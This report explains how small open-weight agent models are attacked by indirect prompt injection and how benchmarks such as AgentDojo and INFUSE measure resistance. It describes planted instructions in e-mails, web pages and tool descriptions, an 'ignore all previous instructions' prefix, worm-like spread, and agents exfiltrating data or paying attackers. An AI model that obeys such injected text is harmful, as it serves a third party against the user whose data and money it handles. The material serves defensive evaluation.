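# Prompt-injection resistance and tool-use skill in small open-weight agent models

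## What is a small open-weight agent, and what is prompt injection?

A large language model takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. It becomes an agent when software called a harness gives it tools (such as functions that fetch or send e-mails), carries out the tool calls it writes, and feeds back the results so that its next step can depend on them. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, and run or retrain it. In this report, a small model has up to about 12 billion parameters, few enough to fit on a single ordinary graphics card after some compression.

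Small models have only recently become plausible agents. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, left out models with 7 and 13 billion parameters because the tasks were too hard for them. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) ran 13 small open models on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, messaging, banking and travel tasks. With no attacker present, Qwen3.5-4B completed 90.7% of the tasks and Qwen3-1.7B completed 17.5%. A model with 4 billion parameters can now do a fair amount of clerical work, though the two papers used different benchmarks, so their results don't measure progress.

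People run small open-weight models for privacy, speed and cost. Large models mostly run in somebody else's data centre, and *Small Models, Big Tasks* (Kavathekar and Kumaraguru, 2025) links this to privacy concerns, delays and high computing costs. A small model can turn a request into a function call on the device itself. Kavathekar and Kumaraguru tested this on a development board with the Snapdragon 8 Gen 2, a chip also used in commercial phones. An assistant that reads private mail is an obvious candidate for running on the device.

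### One run, step by step

Suppose someone asks a local assistant to summarise the new messages in an inbox. The harness first assembles the model's input, which includes the system prompt, with standing instructions from whoever set up the assistant, and descriptions of the tools. Each description gives the tool's name, a sentence on its purpose, and a list of its arguments with their types. The user's request comes after these.

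The model then generates text. It has not seen the mail yet, so a competent model writes a structured tool call, typically a few lines in a fixed data format that name a tool such as `read_inbox` and fill in its arguments, for example `unread_only: true`. Models learn to do this in training from examples of tool use. The call is only text, so it does nothing to the mailbox until the harness finds it in the model's output and runs the matching function. The harness gets back, say, six e-mails, appends them to the input as tool output and runs the model again on the longer text. The model may then write another call, perhaps to open an attachment, or write the summary, which contains no call and therefore ends the loop.

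*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the record of such a run an agent trace. It includes the instructions, tool calls, tool outputs, intermediate steps and final response. The context is the part of the trace that the harness gives the model. In a simple agent like this one, the model works only from the context, with no separate list of who asked for what. An e-mail that arrived at the first step is still in the context at the fifth.

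A chat template, a set of formatting rules that comes with the model, joins the pieces into one text and puts markers around each piece to show its role: system, user, assistant (the model's own earlier output) or tool. Software then splits this text into tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. The model receives a single sequence, from the first word of the system prompt to the last word of the last e-mail.

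The roles are supposed to carry authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a scheme in which system prompts outrank user messages, and tool output is outside content to be used "but never obeyed". This ranking is a convention, and role markers can't enforce it the way an operating system blocks a program from opening a file it lacks permission for. A role marker is just a few more tokens in the sequence, and it changes the output only as far as training has led the model to treat the text inside it differently.

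### The planted instruction

Suppose one of the six e-mails comes from a stranger and contains an instruction for the assistant to find the payroll file and forward it to an outside address before writing the summary. The user never asked for this. If the model writes a call to the file search and then one to the mail tool, a plain harness will carry out both because they are well-formed calls to tools on its list. The user may still get a good summary and not notice that the file was sent.

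In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants an instruction in content that the agent will read, so that the agent serves the attacker. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that feeding retrieved text to a language model blurs the line between data and instructions, so processing an untrusted web page comes close to running untrusted code.

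In one demonstration of this, they used a mock assistant, built on OpenAI's models, that could read and send email and look up an address book. A malicious email got the assistant to forward the message to the user's contacts, where other assistants might read it, so the injection could spread like a computer worm. In tests with Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time, they put the instructions in comments in a web page's code, which the model could read but a browser does not display. They also noticed that an attacker often needed to state only the goal. For example, when the model was told to extract a user's real name without raising suspicion, it came up with the small talk by itself.

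Since the 2023 test on a mock assistant with prepared data, the attack has worked on real products. Schneier on Security's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* covers research on practical attacks against Google's Gemini-powered assistants in production. Ye and colleagues cite a case in which an e-mail invitation let attackers locate a person, extract data and switch on a boiler.

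Indirect injection is easily confused with two older problems, direct injection and jailbreaking. In direct injection, the attacker is the person typing, such as a customer who tells a shop's chatbot to ignore its instructions and print them out. Jailbreaking also usually comes from the user, who tries to get output that the developer trained the model to refuse, often through a role-play in which the rules supposedly do not apply. In the inbox example, the user is the victim, and forwarding a file is something the assistant should do when the user wants it done. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore does not solve the problem, because this instruction is wrong only because of where it came from.

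Some cases fall in between. Greshake and colleagues describe users who copy text from an attacker's website and paste it into the chat, so the planted instruction arrives under the user's own role. Terminology also varies between papers, sometimes enough to mislead. Kavathekar and Kumaraguru report that small models are "generally robust" to prompt injection, but the injection in their experiments was a string of random characters at the end of the user's prompt. Their result measures tolerance for noise and doesn't show whether a model would forward the payroll file.

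### What the attacker controls, and who supplies the protection

A threat model states what an attacker can and cannot do. The usual one for indirect injection lets the attacker control some of the tool output and nothing else. In Xu and colleagues' version, the user, the request, the tools and their documentation are trustworthy. The attacker can write any text in the data that tools for reading return, such as e-mails, files, web pages, reviews or the subject line of a bank transaction. The attacker cannot tamper with the model's weights or the harness. An attack succeeds when the agent takes an action that serves the attacker's goal, and the attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which this happens.

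An attacker cannot change the victim's copy of an open-weight model, but can download an identical copy and privately test different wordings of an injection on it as many times as they like. With a hosted model, every test goes through the provider's service, where someone might notice.

Attack success rates also depend on what counts as success. Xu and colleagues count only attacks whose goal requires a tool call. They exclude 20 of AgentDojo's 949 pairings of a user task with an attack because the attacker in those pairings only wants a certain sentence in the final answer. Greshake and colleagues treated that kind of manipulation as a threat in its own right, including false or slanted summaries and answers that hide a particular source. A summary that omits a warning from the bank could do real damage, but an attack success rate that covers only tool calls would not include it.

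Companies that host models can put protections around them. In early 2023, Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak prompt, and it deleted answers that clearly broke its rules while they were still appearing on the screen. Greshake and colleagues found that prompts the filter caught in the chat window got through when they were inside a web page. Still, the provider could improve the filter for all users at once.

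Someone who downloads a model's weights gets only whatever resistance to injection the training gave the model. The host has to add any other protection, such as an input filter, a log of suspicious calls, or a rule that the user must confirm every outgoing message. The host also makes technical choices that a provider would otherwise make. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), a study of injection attacks on agents, the open models ran on local hardware with their weights compressed to 4 bits each, and the harness had to extract the tool calls from the generated text, while the commercial models used their vendors' built-in tool-calling interfaces. A test result for an open model therefore applies to one particular way of running it and may not carry over unchanged to another set-up.

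### What tool-use benchmarks score

Developers commonly advertise small agent models with scores for tool use. Three benchmarks illustrate what these scores measure, and they differ mainly in how much of a task they cover. According to the survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), early benchmarks tested whether a model could produce a valid call, and later ones tested whether it finished the whole task.

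*API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) is an early tool-use benchmark with 73 working tools and 314 dialogues written by annotators, which contain 753 correct calls. A model's call counts as right if it makes the same database queries or changes as the annotated call and returns the same results. A separate measure, ROUGE-L, compares the wording of the model's replies with reference answers. The tasks have three levels of difficulty: calling a tool the model has already been given, searching for the right tool first, and planning a chain of several calls. At the time, models with 6 or 7 billion parameters got about 20% of the simple calls right and could hardly search or plan.

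*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) has become the standard reference for function calling. It grades most single calls without executing them. The grading program breaks each call down into a syntax tree, a diagram of its grammatical parts. According to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), the program ignores harmless differences in formatting or argument order, but not values of the wrong type. This method makes it easy to test thousands of functions. Some questions have no suitable tool, and for those the model should make no call.

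The leaderboard has moved towards longer tasks. In the fourth version, according to the documentation of the testing toolkit EvalScope, agentic tasks such as web search and memory make up 40% of the overall score and multi-turn conversations 30%. Single calls to curated functions, single calls to user-contributed functions, and a "hallucination" category make up 10% each. Overall scores from an early version and the current one therefore measure rather different things.

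τ-bench goes furthest towards a real job. Its agent works for a shop or an airline, has a written policy to follow, and talks to a customer whom a second language model plays. At the end a program compares the database with the one correct final state and checks that the agent's messages contained the necessary information. Since a customer-service agent has to be dependable, Yao and colleagues also report pass^k, the chance that an agent solves the same task in all of k attempts. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is C(c,k)/C(n,k), the number of ways to choose k successes divided by the number of ways to choose any k trials. An agent with 6 successes in 8 trials has a pass^1 of 75% but a pass^2 of only 15/28, or about 54%. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt and had a pass^8 of around 25%. A successor, τ²-bench,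 adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can operate tools as well, as *MUA-RL* (2025) describes.

None of the three benchmarks includes an attacker in its ordinary tasks, though some tasks reward restraint. An assistant loses points for calling a tool on the Berkeley questions where no tool is suitable, and a τ-bench customer may press for a flight change that the airline's policy forbids. But that pressure comes from the user, through the user's own channel, and the order records and flight listings that the tools return contain only genuine data. τ-bench's scoring would catch some injections if the tasks included them, because a return or cancellation that the customer never requested would leave the database in the wrong state. Without such tasks, an assistant that would forward the payroll file to any stranger who asked can still earn a top score on all three.

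## How is resistance to injected instructions measured?

A test of resistance needs a user's task, an attacker's goal, and a way to check whether each was achieved. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the most widely used test, and Xu and colleagues ran their 13 small models on it. Other benchmarks differ in what the agent does, where the attack text appears, and who or what judges whether the attack worked. Each of these choices affects the score.

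### How AgentDojo works

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks across four simulated settings, or suites. In Workspace (40 tasks), the agent handles e-mail, a calendar and a cloud drive. In Slack (21 tasks), it reads and posts team messages and opens web pages. Banking (16 tasks) covers payments and statements, and Travel (20 tasks) covers flights, hotels, restaurants and car hire. An easy task is to count the user's appointments on a certain day, while the longest take up to 18 tool calls.

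Each suite also has its own injection tasks, which are goals for the attacker, such as e-mailing a security code to an outside address or booking the most expensive hotel in Paris. The software pairs every user task in a suite with every injection task in that suite. The 2024 version had 629 pairs. Version 1.2.2, which Xu and colleagues used, still has 97 user tasks but has 949 pairs.

To run one pair, the software loads a stored state of the simulated world, a set of data objects for the inbox, calendar, files and so on. It then fills placeholders in some of the text fields with the attack text. Each user task comes with a reference sequence of correct tool calls, which helps the designers put the attack somewhere the agent will read. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The agent opens the file and finds the amount and the payee, but also a message telling it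 to send money to another account. It may pay the bill, pay the attacker, do both or do neither.

When the agent stops, one short program checks whether it completed the user's task, and another checks whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Each compares the simulated world before and after the run, reads the agent's final answer, and returns true or false. An agent that calls the injected message suspicious but still sends the money has failed to resist the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred programs to a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

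### The three measures

Let u(t) be 1 if the agent completes user task t with no injection present, and 0 if it doesn't. For a pair of user task t and injection task i, let u(t, i) be 1 if the agent completes t with the injection in place, and let a(t, i) be 1 if the agent achieves the attacker's goal. Then:

- benign utility = sum of u(t) over all user tasks ÷ number of user tasks
- utility under attack = sum of u(t, i) over all pairs ÷ number of pairs
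- attack success rate = sum of a(t, i) over all pairs ÷ number of pairs

In Xu and colleagues' runs the denominators are 97, 949 and, without the 20 pairs that need no tool call, 929.

Utility under attack and attack success rate don't have to add up to 100%, because an agent can fail at both tasks or succeed at both. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) points out that an agent can call the attacker's tool and then return to the user's task. Debenedetti and colleagues define utility under attack a little more strictly, as solving the user's task without side effects from the attack. In practice, how strictly this definition is applied depends on how much each task's checking program checks.

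Benign utility and utility under attack weight user tasks differently, so the difference between them does not measure only the effect of the attacks. Benign utility counts every user task once, while utility under attack counts a task once for each injection task in its suite. In the 2024 version, a Banking task therefore counted nine times and a Slack task five times. This weighting alone makes an agent that is better at banking than at other tasks look better under attack. It may explain why CaMeL, a defence that Xu and colleagues tested, averaged higher utility under attack (27.2%) than benign utility (24.9%), even if the attacks did not help it.

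Small samples also limit the precision of these measurements. If an agent completes 60% of 97 tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points in either direction. The 949 pairs add less precision than their number suggests, because they reuse the same 97 tasks and a few dozen attacker goals, and an agent that can't do a task will usually fail in every pair that contains it. Xu and colleagues therefore compute their error margins for utility under attack by resampling whole user tasks rather than treating each pair as a separate experiment, which would overstate the precision.

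### Other benchmarks

*INJECAGENT* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tests only what a model does immediately after it reads an injected instruction. Its 1,054 cases combine 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions. In one case, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one of the reviews tells the agent to book an appointment. The test assumes that the agent has already fetched the reviews correctly, shows it the prepared result, and records its next action. If the attacker wants to steal data, GPT-4 makes up the data that the tool would return, and the test then checks whether the agent e-mails it out. This method is inexpensive to run, and a weak model can't avoid the attack by failing to find the reviews, but it doesn't test whether an agent can complete a whole task.

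WASP tests web-browsing agents on simulated versions of Reddit and the code-sharing site GitLab. It has 37 tasks without attacks and 84 attacked combinations, according to *Heads of Security* (2026). Some injections state the attacker's goal in the page text, and others tell the agent to click a link whose URL contains the goal, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). WASP's intermediate attack success rate counts every run in which the injection diverts the agent at any point, and its end-to-end rate counts only runs in which the agent finishes the attacker's task.

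*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a weakness in WASP's ordinary tasks. In one task, the agent must comment on a reported problem to say that somebody is working on it. The injection is in the problem's description, which the agent doesn't need to read to post the comment. The paper replaces this task with one in which the agent must check the description for any mention of critical data loss to decide which of two comments to post.

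Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo is too easy a test of defences. By their count, only 6 of its 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. For the rest, a defence can fix the plan in advance and stick to it. AgentDojo also contains few legitimate instructions from third parties, so a defence can discard every instruction in tool output with almost no penalty. On a real checkout page, however, the agent should follow an instruction such as "please log in first".

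AgentDyn has 60 open-ended tasks and 560 attacked pairs in three suites: shopping, GitHub and daily life. Its tasks average 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and each includes at least one helpful instruction that the agent must follow to finish. Li and colleagues also restrict where the attacker can write. AgentDojo puts an injection in the main text of a page belonging to an innocent acquaintance of the user, whereas AgentDyn puts it in an advertising banner, which a stranger could buy. Attacks on Meta-SecAlign 70B, a large open model trained to resist injection, succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo and 9.0% on AgentDyn.

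The difficulty of AgentDyn's tasks is a problem for testing small models. Llama 3.3 70B, which is far too large to count as a small model, completed only 10% of them with no attacker present. A weak small model would probably score close to zero, which would make its attack success rate hard to interpret.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that work at a computer's command line. It includes 40 tasks, such as repairing or deploying a program, and 56 attacks, such as uploading a private key or installing a poisoned software package. The agent writes one command per turn inside an isolated container, and the injections appear in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. Each run gets two verdicts. Programs check the container for traces of the attack, such as a changed password file, and a language model reads the record of the run and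 decides whether the injection influenced the agent's actions.

### Why a low attack success rate can mislead

For an attack to succeed, the model has to adopt the injected goal and then has to carry it out. By the ordinary rule for joint probabilities,

attack success rate = P(model adopts the goal) × P(model carries it out, given that it adopted it).

In an invented example, a clumsy model adopts the injected goal in 60% of attacked runs but carries it out in only 10% of those, so its attack success rate is 0.60 × 0.10 = 6%. A skilled model adopts the goal in 40% of runs and carries it out in 60% of those, so its rate is 0.40 × 0.60 = 24%. Judged by attack success rate, the clumsy model looks four times as safe, although it adopts the injected goal more often. If its developer improved its tool use to the skilled model's level and changed nothing else, its attack success rate would rise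 to 0.60 × 0.60 = 36%.

The attack success rate partly measures tool-use skill, which is the main confound in comparisons of resistance and skill. In their first results, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. They considered this unsurprising, since weak models often fail at the attacker's task even when the injection has worked.

Tests cannot directly observe whether a model has adopted an injected goal, but two of the benchmarks come close. Zhan and colleagues report the two steps of data theft separately. In their basic setting, GPT-4 fetched the private data in 32.7% of cases and sent it to the attacker in 97.7% of those, for an overall rate of 31.9%. OpenOrca-Mistral, built on a 7-billion-parameter model, fetched the data in 5.3% of cases and sent it in 53.8% of those, for an overall rate of 2.9%. Nearly half of the thefts it started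 failed at the e-mail step. The split is imperfect because a model that tries to fetch the data but gets the tool call wrong looks the same as one that never adopted the goal.

The two verdicts in INFUSE allow a similar comparison. The judge counts a run as compromised even if the agent only starts on the attacker's goal, while the programs count it only if they find concrete evidence. For Llama-3.2-3B, the judge's rate was 29.9% and the programs' rate was 16.2%, while for GPT-5 the two were almost equal at 26.3% and 25.8%. In the full collection, which includes runs with defences, the judge flagged 8,573 runs and the programs found evidence in 5,206 of them, or 61%. Nguyen and colleagues inspected 50 disagreements by hand. In most of those that only the judge had flagged, the agent had begun the attacker's task without producing the result. The 61% is only a rough estimate of how often an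 agent that starts the attacker's task completes it, because the judge makes mistakes and the programs sometimes count an ordinary file change as an attack.

An attack success rate near zero may also come from an agent that does almost nothing. Xu and colleagues tested a defence called DRIFT on 15 open models, and no attack succeeded on four of them. With DRIFT, those four completed between 4.7% and 9.5% of the user's tasks under attack, and Xu and colleagues attribute the lack of successful attacks to inaction. In Li and colleagues' main comparison on AgentDyn, CaMeL had an attack success rate of 0% with all four models, but its benign utility (the share of tasks completed when there is no attack) was also 0%.

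An agent can have a low attack success rate because its runs end before the injection can take effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest judged attack success rate in INFUSE, 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness because the test's spending limit cut its runs short. In WASP, an agent can similarly finish its comment without opening the text that contains the injection.

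Unusable outputs are a related problem, especially for small models, which produce more of them. Zhan and colleagues treat an output as unusable if it breaks the required format, repeats the user's tool call or contains nothing of substance. Suppose a model gives 50 usable outputs in 100 attacked cases and obeys the attacker in 10. Its attack success rate is 10% if all the cases count and 20% if only the usable ones do. The 20% figure is closer to the model's tendency to obey injected instructions, while the 10% figure is closer to the risk for somebody running it in that harness. Zhan and colleagues publish both rates but use the one based on usable outputs for their main comparison, and they include only models that gave usable outputs more than half the time.

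These cases are the reason for reporting all three measures. An attack success rate of 2% is a good result if benign utility is 80% and utility under attack is 78%, but it is very weak evidence of resistance if both utilities are 5%. If benign utility is 80% and utility under attack is 20%, the attacker rarely achieves the injected goal but can stop the agent from working, which may be enough for an attacker who only wants disruption. High utility under attack isn't sufficient evidence of resistance either. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked INFUSE runs, but Nguyen and colleagues found that it often treated the injected instruction as another requirement of the task and carried out both.

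### Repeated and adaptive attacks

An attack success rate usually describes one attempt per pair, but an attacker can send more than one e-mail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p = 5%, a single attempt fails 95% of the time, and 15 attempts all fail with probability 0.95^15, or about 46%. The attacker therefore has about a 54% chance of succeeding at least once, which is enough for the attack to work. The pass^k measure in τ-bench also covers repeated attempts, but it measures whether the agent succeeds every time, as a user needs it to.

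Real attempts are not independent, so the formula shows that repeated attempts can be risky but does not reliably predict how often they succeed. One reason is that language models can be nearly deterministic. Xu and colleagues fixed the random seed and set the temperature, which controls how much chance goes into the choice of each word, to zero. With those settings, sending the same e-mail into the same context again should produce much the same response, so the fifteenth copy adds little to the attacker's chance of success.

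Another reason is that an average of 5% can hide large differences between cases. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time in half of the situations and never in the other half. The average is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of 15 attempts in the same situation succeeds is now about 40% on average. In the extreme case, where attacks always succeed in 5% of situations and never in the rest, repetition doesn't help the attacker. AgentDojo's results vary this much. In the 2024 tests, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of cases in the Slack suite, where the attacker controls much of what the tools return. One attack in the Travel suite, which required both a hotel booking and an e-mail with the user's personal details, never succeeded.

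Both of these reasons make the formula too pessimistic. Attackers who learn from their failures have the opposite effect, because each new attempt may be better than the last. A user who notices a strange e-mail and blocks the sender reduces the number of attempts. An attacker who has practised on a copy of an open-weight model may need only one real attempt.

That possibility is the main weakness of static attacks, which are written in advance without regard to the model or defence under test. AgentDojo's standard attack is static. It is a message that appears to come from the user and tells the model that it must do something else before the original task. Small changes in wording can affect how often it succeeds. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded 45.8% of the time when it referred only to "the model" and "the user". Adding the right names raised this to 47.7%, but calling GPT-4o "Claude" cut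 it to 23.7%.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested four wordings of an injection on each task. Counting an attack as successful if any of the four worked raised the success rate by about 10 percentage points over the best single wording. Trying several wordings is a weak form of adaptive attack, in which the attacker revises the injection in response to how the target behaves. A stronger attacker would write new text after each failure, or look for a way around a particular defence. For example, repeating the user's request after every tool call helps against the standard attack, but Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that it would work against an injection that also tells the model to ignore later instructions.

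Static attacks also become less informative once models have been trained on them. Li and colleagues think that developers have probably trained many newer models, including the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families, on common attack templates such as AgentDojo's. A low attack success rate may then show only that the model recognises familiar text. Zhan and colleagues may have seen a similar effect in much older tests, where they began each injection with a fixed phrase telling the model to ignore all previous instructions. The phrase raised the attack success rate from 23.6% to 47.0% for GPT-4 but lowered it from 11.4% to 3.4% for Claude-2, perhaps because it made the attack easier to recognise. A static result is best read as a minimum for what a determined attacker could achieve.

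Some researchers write attacks against their own defences. Xu and colleagues added one attack that asks the agent to open the attacker's web address with a read-only tool, and another that plants a false record matching the description in the user's request. This is better than using only the standard attack, but other people have a stronger motive to break a defence than its designers do.

### How far the verdict depends on the judge

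A program can check whether money moved, but it is harder to write one that recognises every way an agent might have started to help an attacker. INFUSE therefore uses a language model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge for its main results. Three annotators labelled 219 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts, and Nguyen and colleagues compared their labels with those verdicts using Cohen's kappa (κ), which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. It is defined as κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

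The annotators agreed well with one another (κ = 0.85), but GPT-4o-mini agreed much less well with their consensus (κ = 0.53). It disagreed with the human label on only 37 of 211 runs, but most runs were not compromised, so a judge that guessed at the right overall rates would have agreed about six times in ten. Most of GPT-4o-mini's errors were misses: it failed to flag 24 of the 60 runs in which people thought the agent had complied with the attacker.

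Nguyen and colleagues found that the majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human consensus far more closely than a single judge did (κ = 0.92). The sample was hard because they deliberately drew 100 of its 219 runs from cases where the three judges disagreed, so the single judge is probably more accurate on a typical run.

The three judges agreed more closely on averages and rankings than on individual verdicts. On 2,996 shared runs they found attack success rates of 19.5%, 18.9% and 18.4%, and they ranked the models in nearly the same order. GPT-4o-mini was more lenient towards models from its own developer, by 2.4 percentage points. When it judged 388 runs a second time, it gave the same verdict on 90.2%. Judge error could therefore explain a 2-point difference between two models in INFUSE but is unlikely to explain a 20-point one.

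### How far it depends on the harness

INFUSE's main results come from Mini-SWE-Agent, a plain harness in which the model can only write commands. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded there and repeated them with the same model and task in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial harnesses that offer structured tools. Of 456 attacks, 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. The share ranged from 9.3% for GPT-5-Nano in Codex CLI to 35.7% for Gemini 3 Flash in Claude Code.

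The result does not mean that the commercial harnesses are 78% safer, because the experiment used only attacks that had already worked in the first harness. A few of those had worked by luck, so some decline was guaranteed, and any attacks that would succeed only in the second harness were left out. Some of the decline may also be due to inaction again, since GPT-4o-mini completed only 20.5% of the users' tasks in Claude Code and 13.6% in Codex CLI. All five models were commercial, so the size of the effect for small open models is unknown. But the experiment supports the earlier point that a test result may not carry over to another set-up. *Harness Matters* (2026) makes the same complaint about tests of web agents, whose findings often apply only to the specific agents tested.

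Results sometimes depend on a single sentence in the system prompt. In AgentDyn, agents kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation, for example before using a one-time password from an e-mail. Li and colleagues told them to complete all tasks without asking, so that the runs could finish. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it removes a check that might have protected a real user.

### How far it depends on where the injection sits

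An agent reads tool descriptions as well as tool output. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters which of the two contains an attack. They ran 13 models on AgentDojo's four suites, putting the same attack text in either a tool's output or its description and keeping everything else unchanged.

The location of the injected text had a large effect on some models. Gemini 3 Flash had an average attack success rate of 8.8% when the text was in the tool output and 74.6% when it was in the tool description, while GPT-4.1 went from 54.9% to 6.8%. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (44.9%, 95% confidence interval 39.7% to 52.6%) changed order, meaning the safer model in one test was the less safe one in the other. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs, so Sakib and colleagues could learn very little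 from the tool-output results about which models resist injections in tool descriptions.

Most models were less extreme. For each model, Sakib and colleagues calculated how much testing tool output alone underestimates the worse of the two rates. The average was 9.1 percentage points, but the median was only 1.4, because Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 account for most of the average. They also used three suites to predict which position would be more dangerous for a model in the fourth, and were right 76.9% of the time. So which position is more dangerous for a model seems fairly stable across kinds of task, although 13 models are too few for a precise estimate.

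The owner of a small local agent can rely on the tool-output figures if they wrote the tools or got them from a reliable source, as the usual threat model assumes. If the tools come from strangers, those figures aren't enough, because the tool descriptions could also contain injected instructions.

An injection's position within a single tool output also matters. Debenedetti and colleagues found that GPT-4o was most vulnerable to injections near the end of the text, with average success rates of up to 70%. INFUSE places 50 of its 56 attacks at the end of the file or message that contains them, which favors the attacker. An ordinary attacker can choose the last line of an e-mail but usually can't control whether the harness puts other e-mails after it.

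## Do models that use tools better resist injections better?

Models that use tools better generally don't resist injections better. Among small open-weight models, those that complete more of the user's tasks also tend to carry out more of the attacker's. The correlation is weak, and it shrinks or reverses in tests that use different models, attacks or measures of skill.

Debenedetti and colleagues saw the same tendency in AgentDojo's first results in 2024. Those models are now out of date, but Xu and colleagues have since run 15 open models, most of them recent, on the same benchmark. They first tested each model without defences, using AgentDojo's plain tool-calling loop and its standard attack, a message in the tool output written to look as if it came from the user. The models come from Alibaba (Qwen), Google (Gemma), Meta (Llama), IBM (Granite), Mistral (Ministral) and Liquid AI (LFM).

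| Model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Successful attacks (of 929) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.5% | 14.2% | 63 | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6% | 17.8% | 33 | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.0% | 25.6% | 115 | 12.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 38.1% | 38.5% | 6 | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.4% | 36.1% | 181 | 19.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 49.5% | 41.2% | 75 | 8.1% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 52.6% | 47.1% | 131 | 14.1% |
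| Qwen3-4B-2507 | 61.9% | 50.3% | 156 | 16.8% |
| Qwen3-32B (larger) | 66.0% | 50.7% | 278 | 29.9% |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 72.2% | 68.3% | 115 | 12.4% |
| Granite-4.2-8B | 75.3% | 56.0% | 296 | 31.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 81.4% | 63.4% | 357 | 38.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 90.7% | 80.9% | 191 | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (larger) | 90.7% | 77.9% | 211 | 22.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.8% | 84.4% | 114 | 12.3% |

### How closely skill and vulnerability go together

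Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) is a simple way to summarise such a table. Rank the models from lowest to highest on each of two measures, and let d be the difference between a model's two ranks. For n models,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)).

The result is 1 if both measures put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For benign utility and attack success in the table, the squared differences add up to 211, which gives a ρ of about 0.62. This value is calculated from the table, not taken from the paper, but it agrees with Xu and colleagues' statement that the undefended agent follows injections more often as the model gets stronger.

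Qwen3.5-9B alone contributes nearly half of that 211. It has the highest benign utility but the fifth-lowest attack success, so its d is 10 and its d² is 100. Leaving it out raises ρ to about 0.79, while leaving out the two larger models hardly changes ρ (0.63). However, there is no good reason to drop Qwen3.5-9B, since it shows that a small model can be very good at the user's tasks without being among the easiest to attack.

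The estimate of 0.62 is also imprecise because it comes from only 15 models. A rough 95% interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.86, and even that range depends on treating the models as independent. Eight are Qwen models and three are Gemma models, so a behavior that one developer trains into a whole family is counted several times.

Individual pairs of models can differ greatly from the overall trend. LFM2.5-2.6B completes more than twice as many tasks as Qwen3-4B, but 115 attacks succeeded against each. Gemma-4-E2B completes about twice as many tasks as Llama-3.1-8B, and six attacks succeeded against it, compared with 33 against Llama-3.1-8B.

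In these runs, vulnerability seems to depend more on a model's skill than on its size. Larger models usually have more skill, and the attack success rate rises with size in both the Qwen3 series, from 6.8% at 1.7 billion parameters to 29.9% at 32 billion, and the Gemma 4 series, from 0.6% to 38.4%. But rates also vary widely among four models that each have about 8 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B, the least skilled of the four, has the lowest rate at 3.6%, and Granite-4.2-8B, the most skilled, has the highest at 31.9%. Only the two in between, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B, are out of order.

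### Successive versions of one model

Comparing successive models of about the same size from one developer removes some of the differences between model families. Of the three Qwen models with 4 billion parameters, each newer one was better at the user's tasks and easier to attack. Benign utility rose from 33.0% for Qwen3-4B to 61.9% for its later version, Qwen3-4B-2507, and 90.7% for Qwen3.5-4B. The attack success rate rose from 12.4% to 16.8% to 20.6%.

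In the next size up, benign utility nearly doubled between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, from 47.4% to 93.8%, while the attack success rate fell from 19.5% to 12.3%. Within the Qwen3.5 generation, the 4B and 9B models are almost equally good at the tasks, but the 9B model fell to 40% fewer attacks. For the inbox assistant, Qwen3.5-9B is better than Qwen3-8B on all three measures.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of tool-use skill, because a new model version changes many things at once. Its developer may have used different data, a different chat template and different safety training, possibly including examples of AgentDojo's own attack. The comparisons do show that a gain in skill doesn't determine whether a model becomes more or less vulnerable.

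### How much of the link is only the ability to finish?

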